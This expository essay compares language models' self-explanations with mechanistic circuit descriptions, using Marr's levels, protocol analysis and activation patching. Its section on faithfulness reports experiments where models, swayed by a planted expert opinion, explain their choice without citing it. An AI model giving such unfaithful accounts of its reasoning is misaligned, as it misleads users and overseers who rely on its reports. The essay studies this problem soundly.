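# Marr's levels, multiple realizability and the matching of verbal reports to mechanisms

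## Self-explanations, circuits and the problem of comparing them

People usually explain what they do by naming beliefs, desires, reasons and steps of thought, while neuroscientists explain the same behaviour by cells, connections and electrical signals. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists have argued for decades about whether one kind of account reduces to the other, whether the two compete, and whether an everyday explanation can be correct if it leaves out the brain. These questions have recently been extended to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can produce an answer and then, on request, give an explanation of how it reached that answer. Anyone who has a copy of the model can also record every number inside it while it runs, and change any of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries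 to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts and steps that people can understand, can therefore compare the model's explanation with what happened inside it.

### How a model answers, and how it explains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out in their plain account of the process. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is then at each position. Both add their output to the running vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,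 write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, in effect as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h is the running vector, a the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from these. One trip through the stack is a forward pass, and it yields one token. To write a sentence the model runs again and again, each time with the newest token appended to its input.

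When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model takes the original question, its answer and the new request as input and generates an explanation in new forward passes. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, calls this a separate computation and notes that it isn't guaranteed to use the internal state that drove the original decision. The model could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

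Although the later passes are separate, attention lets them draw on internal states at the earlier tokens. Information never flows backwards from later tokens to earlier ones, so those states are the same ones the model had when it answered. *Latent Introspection* (2026) relies on this in its experiments, which add a vector representing a concept to the model's internal states during the first turn of a conversation, remove it, and ask about it in the second turn. The wording of both turns is fixed, so a model that detects the addition has to get the information from the stored states. An explanation can therefore draw on the original computation, but this does not establish that any particular explanation does.

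### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A self-explanation is what a person or a model says, in ordinary language, about why or how it produced an answer or action. Some writers also use the term for chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, chain-of-thought can influence the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input.

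In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish two qualities one might want in a self-explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks, or how closely it resembles human reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A model may get a question wrong and correctly describe the bad reasoning behind the error, or it may give a fluent, sensible account that omits the deciding factor. They worry more about the second case, and cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

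Readers can rate an explanation's plausibility directly, but faithfulness is harder to assess because it concerns a process they cannot see. Researchers have so far relied on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results vary across tasks and models.

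Eftekharizadeh's own experiment shows how wide the gap can be. Each multiple-choice question was preceded by a sentence reporting that a domain expert had settled on option (X), which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate at which three small open models chose (X) by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of around 22 percent. Eftekharizadeh then asked four models, including these three, why they had chosen (X). The explanations credited the expert's opinion in at most 1.8 percent of cases for three of the models and in 6.4 percent for the fourth. An explanation that cites only the merits of (X) leaves out the expert's sentence, which made the difference. But the transcripts don't show whether the computation behind the explanation used that sentence without mentioning it or never used it at all, and Eftekharizadeh stresses that the two look identical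 from outside.

Other evidence is more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared how well one set of models predicted the behaviour of another with and without its self-explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations carry information about what a model's answers depend on. They may still be poor guides to the steps that produce those answers, since two quite different procedures can depend on the same facts in the same way.

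### Circuits and how researchers find them

The other description of the same answer is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph. The full graph shows everything that feeds into everything else during a forward pass, and the circuit includes only the nodes and links that contribute to the behaviour. The nodes may be whole MLPs, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) or something finer.

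In a small textbook case, a model is given the sequence A B C A B and should continue with C. In a two-layer network, an attention head in the first layer stores information about the previous token at each position, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches the current token against this stored information, attends to the position of C, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

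To find circuits, researchers have to change a network's activity as well as record it. The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which most of the field calls activation patching; Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat the two names as synonyms. It replaces part of the network's internal activity with the activity from another input. Lincroft and colleagues give an example on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that takes three runs:

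1. In the clean run the model receives "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
2. In the altered run it receives "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The experimenter saves the internal activity.
3. In the patched run the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the experimenter overwrites the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" with the one saved from "Tower". Everything downstream computes as usual. The model now predicts "Paris".

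The text of the third prompt contains nothing about Paris, so the new answer must have come in through the replaced vector.

Many patches move the output only part of the way, and researchers therefore score them. Let M be some number read off the output, such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". The effect of replacing component S on input x is then

effect of S on x = M(ordinary run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

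and a large value means that the answer depended on what S was carrying.

The choice of second prompt determines which parts of the network activation patching locates. Heimersheim and Nanda pair the Colosseum sentence with several others. Pairing it with an Italian version locates the parts that track language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. Pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. Patching does not locate components that handle features common to both prompts.

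The direction of the swap also matters. Copying altered activity into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while copying clean activity into an altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B are both intact. Altering A alone changes the output, but restoring A alone doesn't bring the output back, because B is still altered. If C needs only one of the two, altering A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone brings the output back.

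One patch supports a claim about one site and one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the same information may also be stored elsewhere, and that the site may be irrelevant for other prompts. To find a circuit, researchers patch across layers, positions and many prompts. One automated method works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and discarding those whose replacement changes the score by less than a chosen threshold. Researchers then overwrite everything outside the surviving circuit with activity from altered inputs and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. It is unrelated to the faithfulness of a self-explanation, which is whether the explanation is accurate. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically account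 for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

Some circuits are traced in a substitute for part of the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), working at the AI company Anthropic, replace a model's MLPs with a more readable substitute trained to imitate them, and trace the steps there. Their largest substitute for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. They add corrections for each prompt they study, then perturb the original network to test whether it responds as the traced steps predict. They found broad agreement, with some deviations. A circuit is therefore also a description of the network, with gaps of its own.

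### The older form of the problem

People judged one another's explanations long before anyone could patch a neural network. In everyday life they explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. When a woman says, "I left because I was bored," nobody rejects her explanation for not mentioning neurons. A complete recording of her brain that evening would not contain the word "bored", but that would be no reason to doubt her.

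The sciences also accept different descriptions at different levels. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of physics and chemistry, where one theory describes quarks and gluons, another protons and neutrons, and a third atoms and bonds. Each theory has its own variables, and no one considers it a defect that quantities computed at one level differ from those computed at another.

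The woman's explanation that she left the party because she was bored can still be false. Perhaps she was enjoying herself and left when a former employer walked in. If she would have stayed had he not come, boredom was not the reason, and her friends can work this out without a brain scan. Brain evidence could also help if we knew which brain states amount to being bored, but finding that out is most of the difficulty.

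### Two sources of mismatch

A self-explanation will hardly ever match a circuit description word for word, since the first refers to facts and reasons and the second to heads, layers and vectors. They may differ because the explanation is false, or because both are correct but differ in grain, meaning how finely they distinguish the states of the same process.

Suppose the model that answered "Rome" explains that it remembered where the Colosseum is. The patching experiment describes a vector at one token in layer 20. The two descriptions sound nothing alike, but the experiment fits the explanation, because replacing the network's information about the landmark changes the city in its answer. Now suppose a model that chose (X) after reading the expert's verdict explains that (X) follows from the facts in the question. This explanation is also much coarser than any circuit, but its fault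 is that it leaves out the expert's sentence, without which the model would usually have answered differently. Giving the explanation in more or less detail would not fix this omission.

Other cases are less clear. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's report that it "carried the one" in an addition with a traced circuit that worked differently. Whether the report is false or only coarse depends on what a speaker claims by using that phrase.

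Treating every mismatch between a report and a mechanism as a falsehood would rule out "I was bored" along with the model's explanations, but no self-explanation could be wrong if every mismatch were excused as a difference of grain. Automated comparisons also require a choice of grain. *NeuroFaith* (2025), a method for checking self-explanations against internal states, has to specify which part of the network it will interpret (the running vector, the attention output or the MLP output) before comparing them.

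A circuit can contradict a self-explanation only on points the self-explanation makes a claim about, so we need to know which level it describes before we count a mismatch against it. "I added the numbers" states what the system computed, "I added the units first" states a procedure, and a remark about layer 20 describes the machinery. The vision scientist David Marr drew the best-known division of this kind.

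Another question is whether the report accurately describes the mechanism at that level. If a model adds the units first, some internal state should hold their sum, and swapping that state for one from a different problem should change the answer in a predictable way. Researchers can test this with interchange interventions once someone has proposed which states correspond to which steps. A formal theory of abstraction defines when the correspondence holds.

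The circuit used as the standard may also not be the only one available. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a copying task much like the A B C A B example. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction. The circuits differed in structure, but further tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. If an explanation agreed with one of these circuits and disagreed with another, the disagreement would reveal little about the explanation. The choice of standard already has practical consequences, because Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, treat the output of interpretability methods as ground truth and train models to reproduce it, for instance by predicting what a patch will do.

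Finally, a report may describe a process that had no part in causing it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists accuracy and grounding as separate requirements for a report about an internal state. The report is accurate if it describes the state correctly, and grounded if it causally depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report. A model might have learned from human writing that people remember where landmarks are, and might produce "I remembered where the Colosseum is" whatever had happened inside it. The sentence could then be true without being evidence of how the model arrived at "Rome".

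## Marr's three levels of analysis

By the 1970s neuroscientists could record from single nerve cells in the visual system, and some of them expected such recordings to explain vision. Horace Barlow proposed in 1972 that a description of what each cell does, and of how other cells influence it, would be enough to understand how the nervous system functions. David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that nobody could understand how two eyes give an impression of depth by thinking about neurons alone, because one also has to know what problem the neurons are solving. He compared this approach to trying to understand flight by studying feathers, whose structure makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

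Marr held that understanding any machine that processes information requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps it follows. The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps.

### The cash register

Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the book's first chapter, illustrates the levels with the cash register at a supermarket checkout. What it computes is addition, which takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. To explain why it adds prices and doesn't multiply them, Marr points to what shoppers already expect of a bill:

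- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something (a + 0 = a).
- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference (a + b = b + a).
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference to the total ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)).
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall (a + (−a) = 0).

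These conditions are not quite enough to define addition, although Marr says it is a theorem that they do. A register that charged the cube root of a³ + b³ for items priced a and b would satisfy all four rules, but it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. A further rule, for instance that raising the price of an item by a cent raises the bill by a cent, would exclude this function. Adding such a rule fits Marr's plan of finding constraints that only one function satisfies.

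None of this settles how the register adds. At the algorithmic level, the designer must choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure for combining them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information explicit and other information hard to recover. For example, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals, or a power of two in binary. Addition is easy in both notations, but arithmetic is harder in Roman numerals, especially multiplication. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. Other procedures would produce the same totals, and an engineer might prefer one that is faster or less affected by small errors in the data.

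The implementation level of a cash register consists of wires and transistors, or gears in an older machine. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register, using quite different equipment. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe using a standard unbeatable algorithm. Philosophers call the possibility of carrying out the same algorithm with different equipment multiple realizability, and some use it to argue for the independence of psychology.

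### How loosely the levels are tied

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". There is a wide choice at each level, and explaining one raises questions that have little to do with the other two. But when an imaginary critic near the end of *Vision* asks whether the levels are fully independent, Marr replies, "Not really". The task alone determines the computational theory, but the algorithm depends heavily on that theory and also on the hardware. For example, brains have thousands of times more connections than cells, which suits them to algorithms that do many things at once.

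Hardware can even rule out an algorithm. Neurons are slow, so a person who answers within a second has time for only about a hundred sequential steps. Chater and Oaksford apply this limit to a simple procedure for adding two numbers, which moves 1 at a time from the second number to the first until the second is zero. It would need a million steps to add a million and a million, a sum most people can do in under a second. We can therefore rule out this procedure without finding the neurons that do the adding.

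Because the levels are only loosely related, a phenomenon may need explaining at only one or two of them. Afterimages, such as the one left by a light bulb, are explained mainly by the physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A network of neurons with two stable states is presumably part of the explanation, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that failed to mention that the drawing fits two different solid objects.

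Marr thought that anatomy bears mostly on implementation. He thought measurements of what people perceive bear more directly on the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways when the task becomes hard or information is missing. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded from such measurements that the brain does not use their first algorithm for computing depth from two eyes, so they replaced the algorithm but kept the computational theory. Marr urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, particularly before anyone has a clear idea of what the neurons need to compute.

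### Same answers, same procedure

Two machines can produce the same sums but add in different ways. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two programs weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn (1984) argued that a psychological model should aim for strong equivalence. A self-explanation that describes a procedure has to meet the same standard, because correct sums are not evidence that a person or machine added by carrying digits.

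Whether two algorithms are the same depends on what counts as a single step. Pylyshyn uses the term "functional architecture" for the set of basic operations a system can perform. One computer may fetch a stored item directly by name while another has to search a tape for it, so a retrieval that takes one step on the first will take many on the second.

Pylyshyn allowed several kinds of evidence for strong equivalence. Some evidence about intermediate states comes from eye movements, hand movements and what people report while thinking aloud, although they may miss steps or rationalise afterwards. Errors are also useful. Researchers found that children's seemingly random mistakes in subtraction made sense if the children were following detailed but faulty rules.

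Timing was the most widely used evidence about which algorithm a system runs. The total time means little because it also depends on the computer's speed, so the useful measure is how the time grows as the input changes. Each extra digit adds roughly one step when adding in columns, but multiplies the number of steps by about ten when counting up, as in Chater and Oaksford's example. The inference assumes that time tracks the number of steps, and Pylyshyn gives cases where it doesn't, such as a computer delayed because a disk arm has a long way to travel.

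People can also produce a pattern of timing because of what they know. In an experiment by Stephen Kosslyn, people memorised a map, imagined it, and moved their attention from one landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were further apart, and most researchers concluded that mental images have something like spatial extent. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, reports a variation in which people imagined a light going off at one place and coming on at another. The relation between distance and time disappeared. He thinks the people in the original task were reproducing how long they believed a real scan would take. He calls a process cognitively penetrable if beliefs and goals can alter it in this way, and takes penetrability as a sign that the process is not part of the architecture.

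According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, neither processing times nor verbal reports can favour one computational model over another unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. Researchers would then have to study mental procedures and the brain together. In response to a similar worry, Pylyshyn argued that all sciences infer hidden structure from limited observations, and that psychologists can rely on a measure when several independent methods agree with it.

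In language models, timing helps little within a single forward pass, because the vectors go through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. But researchers can inspect and replace the kind of intermediate states that Pylyshyn had to infer.

### The knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a level of description immediately above the level of programs and symbols. At this level, an agent has goals, possible actions and knowledge. It obeys a law that Newell calls the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The description doesn't specify the agent's parts, how it stores its knowledge, or the steps by which it works out what to do.

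Many everyday explanations belong at Newell's knowledge level. "It answered Rome because it knows where the Colosseum is" could be true of a tourist, a guidebook author or a language model. A circuit analysis could refute this explanation by showing that information about the Colosseum played no part in the answer, but not by showing that the information was in an unexpected layer. The knowledge level is close to Marr's computational level, but Marr asks which function a system computes and why that function suits the task, while Newell predicts what an agent will do from what it knows and wants.

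Pylyshyn adopted a version of Newell's scheme, with a rule about when to move to a higher level. One should look first for a physical explanation, then for one in terms of symbols and programs, and appeal to beliefs and goals only to explain the regularities that remain. This rule keeps people from attributing beliefs to thermostats. Pylyshyn illustrates the levels with questions about a pocket calculator. Faint printing has an electrical or mechanical explanation, but explaining why the calculator takes longer to compute the logarithms of large numbers requires knowing its algorithm. Saying that it computes logarithms at all is a further claim, because it relates the calculator's symbols to mathematical objects. If the last digit is sometimes off by one, the cause may be the size of the storage registers, which he places between the physical and symbolic levels.

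### Full access to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete access to a system's internal activity, which researchers can also have with a language model, makes its algorithm easy to find. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the first Apple computers and, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely. Jonas and Kording simulated it transistor by transistor and studied it as a neuroscientist would study a brain, treating the three games as its behaviours. They recorded the activity of the transistors while the games ran, disabled transistors one at a time to see which games would still start, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the results.

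The methods picked out interesting structure in the data but, Jonas and Kording concluded, did not meaningfully describe the chip's "hierarchy of information processing", the organisation that leads from transistors through logic gates to the running of a program. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, which argues for carefully studying behaviour alongside the brain, stresses that the right answer was known beforehand and could be drawn as a flow chart, yet interventions on the processor still failed to explain how it worked.

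Disabling parts of a chip could mislead researchers about what those parts do. Suppose that the loss of one transistor stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games running. The transistor may belong to a general-purpose adder whose faulty result matters to only one of the games. It would be wrong to call it the Donkey Kong transistor, because no part of the chip is devoted to that game.

The study is evidence about how a set of methods performs without a hypothesis about what the chip was computing. It doesn't prove that the lowest level lacks the necessary information, since the simulation contained everything needed to run the games. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could have fed it pairs of numbers and checked the output. The chip may also be a poor comparison for the brain. Engineers designed the 6502 as a hierarchy of modules, and Wu Tsai Neurosciences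 Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain is organised that way. The same doubt applies to a language model, because its internal organisation comes from training.

### What the computational level is, and whether it stands alone

Philosophers have long disagreed about what Marr's computational level contains. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, review four readings. On the first, the computational level only states the phenomenon, and the lower levels explain it. On the second, computational and algorithmic accounts are both incomplete sketches of a mechanism, which researchers later fill in. On the third, the computational level describes an idealised competence, and the lower levels describe actual performance. On the fourth, the computational level is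 a mathematical theory that explains by specifying the function the system computes.

Bechtel and Shagrir think all of these neglect Marr's "why", the reason a system computes what it does, which they think lies in its environment. Their example is a group of neurons that helps to control the eyes. The neurons receive signals about eye velocity and integrate them, adding up the velocity over time, to produce signals about eye position. They compute integration because the eye's actual position is the integral of its velocity. A network that computed something else, such as the factors of a number, would not move the eyes to the right place.

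Marr's cash register example best fits the reading on which the computational level includes why a function is computed, since Marr spends most of the example on shoppers' expectations and says little about the fact that the machine adds. The choice of reading also affects what a self-explanation can get wrong. If the computational level only states the phenomenon, then "I added the numbers" just identifies what needs explaining. But a model could name the right function and still be wrong about why it computes it if the level includes the reason.

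The other dispute is whether the levels are separate subjects or simplified descriptions of one mechanism. Philosophers who take the second view, often called mechanists, doubt that explanations at the higher levels can stand on their own. Bechtel and Shagrir agree that an algorithm is abstracted from a mechanism, but hold that the abstraction explains something a list of the parts does not. They describe a pattern from gene regulation in which two components inhibit each other. Under a broad range of conditions, the pair acts as a switch that a strong signal turns on and that stays on until the signal falls much lower. A biologist could not learn from the chemistry of one such pair that pairs made of different molecules behave the same way.

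That position seems right for algorithms. Because the levels are only loosely coupled, a procedure for adding doesn't determine which parts of a system carry it out, but evidence about those parts can still count against a claim about the procedure.

### Where weights and attention heads belong

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts research methods by Marr's levels. It places the study of the training objective, predicting the next token, at the computational level. Its example is GPT-4 (2023), which counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. A person would find the two counts about equally hard. The result makes sense if the model is partly computing which text is likely.

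Ku and colleagues place behavioural methods borrowed from psychology, such as the analysis of systematic errors and similarity judgments, at the algorithmic level. They place attention heads, circuits and activation patching at the implementation level. This classification helps organise the field, but a method at one level can produce findings about another. Activation patching, for example, intervenes on a network's components, but researchers often use it to support claims about the steps of an algorithm. Ku and colleagues describe some results of implementation-level work as algorithms spread over many parts, and they concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

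Other writers divide the levels differently. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat the computer's logic gates as the physical substrate and the matrix multiplications of the transformer (the standard design of a language model) as a well-defined algorithm. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, puts both the transformer's architecture and the hardware at the implementation level and says that the algorithmic level is the one still poorly understood. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, expects such disagreement. She calls Marr's scheme a leaky abstraction when applied to these models and says that where to place its boundaries is "a choice that needs to be argued for".

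If a company moves a model to a different make of chip, the weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the attention heads stay the same, so they are not hardware in the sense that transistors are. If it trains a second model from a different random start, other heads may end up doing the same job, so the heads are not the algorithm either. Before proposing three levels, Marr (1976) distinguished four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware that realises them. Heads and weights fit the third level, and chips the fourth.

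A person could check every multiplication in a model and still not know whether it carries digits when it adds, even though Keller and Eisenmann are right that the multiplications specify exactly how input becomes output. Marr said much the same of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies. He thought it pointless to study the method through the transistors of the computer running it. When the question is whether a model's self-explanation is true, it is therefore reasonable to treat the heads and weights as the implementation and the procedure they carry out as the algorithm, and to ignore the chips.

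### One behaviour at three levels

GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom left the station, Tom handed the map to". The likely next word is "Anna".

At the computational level, the model takes a sentence in which one of two people gives something away and returns the name of the other. It does so because its training rewarded likely continuations, and in ordinary text people rarely hand things to themselves. Behaviour alone could refute the claim about what the model computes, since it might only return whichever name has occurred once. The two functions give different results for "Anna and Tom left the station. Anna was cold. Tom handed the map to", where both names occur twice. If the model predicted both names about equally, the description would overstate what it computes. If a model trained on text without this regularity behaved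 the same way, that would cast doubt on the claim about why.

The algorithmic description is a procedure that finds the names so far, detects which one is repeated, excludes it, and outputs the one that remains. A rival procedure uses the grammar to identify who is handing something over and excludes that person. Both give "Anna" for the original sentence, so they are weakly equivalent on sentences of that form. An interchange intervention could distinguish them. The experimenter replaces the internal state that supposedly marks the repeated name with the corresponding state from "Anna and Tom left the station. Anna was cold. A guard handed the map to", in which Anna is repeated but does not hand anything over. If the first procedure is correct, the answer to the original sentence should change to "Tom". If the answer never changes, wherever in the network the experimenter looks for that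 state, the first procedure is wrong.

Suppose a larger model used the repetition procedure and explained, "I chose Anna because Tom was the one handing over the map." This would be a false account of the model's steps but a correct reason why "Anna" is the sensible answer, and that reason would be consistent with the circuit.

At the implementation level, the description lists the parts that produce the behaviour. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which Kelly reports they sorted into seven classes with different functions. Experimenters can test the list by disabling those heads, or by disabling everything else. If the model still answered "Anna" without any of the 26, the list would be wrong or incomplete, though the heads that replaced them might be following the same procedure.

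## What human verbal reports can describe

For much of the twentieth century, most experimental psychologists distrusted people's accounts of their own thinking and so avoided deciding what those accounts are evidence for. Behaviourists had discredited introspection, in which trained observers described the contents of their own minds, and the suspicion spread to anything else a person might say about thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) pointed out that the same experimenters accepted a spoken "yes" or a spoken solution as hard data. Ericsson and Simon proposed treating remarks about thinking like reaction times or eye movements, as behaviour that a theory has to explain, without having to assume that the remarks are true.

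Suppose an experimenter asks someone who has just solved a puzzle, "Did you use subgoals?" A "yes" is weak evidence that they did, because a person could say it without remembering anything about the solution. If they describe a particular subgoal without prompting, and it fits the moves they made, the remark is hard to explain unless they remember the steps.

### What a person can report

Ericsson and Simon built their theory on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to, or "heeding". Some of these also enter long-term memory, which holds far more but takes longer to search. People can report what is in short-term memory now and any earlier contents they can still retrieve. If they never heeded something, they can only infer it.

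Someone who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from long-term memory in one step. They can report the two digits, the intention to add and the 7, but not how the 7 came to mind. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 might attend to a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, and could report all of these. Ericsson and Simon expected people to be able to report steps as short as a second or two. Recognising a familiar pattern may take a tenth of a second or less and leaves no intermediate steps to report, and the activity of neurons is even less accessible. In Marr's terms, their model allows people to report an algorithm in fairly coarse steps, but not its implementation.

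Practice reduces what a person can report. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available to inspect. An expert may therefore be able to report less than a beginner about how they worked out the same sum.

When people think aloud, they say whatever they are paying attention to. They can speak thoughts that are already in words directly, but they have to find words for images, which may slow them a little. According to the model, neither should change the course of their thinking. Asking them for an explanation does change it, because they then have to relate their thoughts to information that the task had not brought to mind.

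An explanation given afterwards also depends on memory. Right after a short task, people can still recall some of what they attended to. After a long series of trials, a question such as "How did you do these tasks?" calls for a general answer. People may remember their procedure, generalise from the few trials they recall, work through a trial again and describe that, or describe how they think such tasks ought to be done. The experimenter cannot tell from the answer alone which of these they did.

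Answering a "why" question usually requires information the person never attended to. A shopper, for example, attends to the goods but not to their effect on her decision. If asked about that effect, she has to infer it, much as an onlooker would. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, a boy had learned to predict from a set of patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked him how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns. Ericsson and Simon think he had no memory of the difference to report and made up the description because the experimenters insisted on one.

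### Matching a transcript to a procedure

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed protocol analysis, a method for working out a person's problem-solving procedure from a recording of them thinking aloud. The analyst describes the problem as a series of states, which consist of what the solver knows so far, and operators, which are the steps from one state to the next.

In one of the puzzles they used, each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a different digit, and the solver knows at the start that D is 5. A solver's first remarks might translate as follows:

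| Remark | Operator | What the solver now believes |
|---|---|---|
| "Two fives are ten, so T is zero." | Work through the right-hand column | T = 0, carry 1 |
| "Two L's and the one I carried, so R is odd." | Work through the next column | T = 0, R is odd |
| "Five plus G is R, so G is even." | Work through the left-hand column | T = 0, R is odd, G is even |

The third remark is a mistake, because the solver has forgotten that the left-hand column may also receive a carried 1. The solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970, so G is 1. A program that never forgets a carry could reach the same solution, but it would not pass through the state in the last row, so it would be a poor model of this solver. The transcript therefore helps to show whether a model and a person use the same algorithm, which Pylyshyn called strong equivalence.

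Newell and Simon wrote programs whose steps could be compared with a transcript of a person's verbal report. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of the best-known program's output on a logic problem. The program has reached "(P or Q) and R" and must turn it into "(Q or P) and R". It sets the goal of reducing the difference between the left-hand parts, applies a rule that reverses an "or", and determines that the result is identical to the target. A student who said, "I just need to turn the P and the Q around," would have reported the same goal and rule.

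The analysis took a lot of work. According to a tutorial from Poplog, a programming system used in teaching artificial intelligence, a transcript can run to hundreds of utterances, and the researcher has to divide it into the smallest units of thought. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) described a program, PAS-I, that was meant to automate part of this work by inferring a solver's changing knowledge from their words. Neither the analysts nor PAS-I used any information about the brain. They matched the transcript to a procedure, and a good match would have been equally strong evidence for that procedure whichever neurons carried it out.

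A remark can still be wrong by this standard, because the solver's moves may contradict it. Reports that people give while they work have matched their behavior well. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people said where they would put each card, and they put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Stating a rule in advance may also help a person follow it, so the result is better evidence of consistency than of insight into a process already under way. A solver's silence about a step is much weaker evidence that the step didn't happen. Someone who never mentions carrying may still have carried, since people leave out steps that are automatic or that pass too quickly.

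### The stocking study

The best-known evidence against self-explanations comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 people four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, cites Wilson and Nisbett's 1978 report, in which the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices from left to right. It also mentions a 2006 replication with mixed results.

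When Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if the question were strange.

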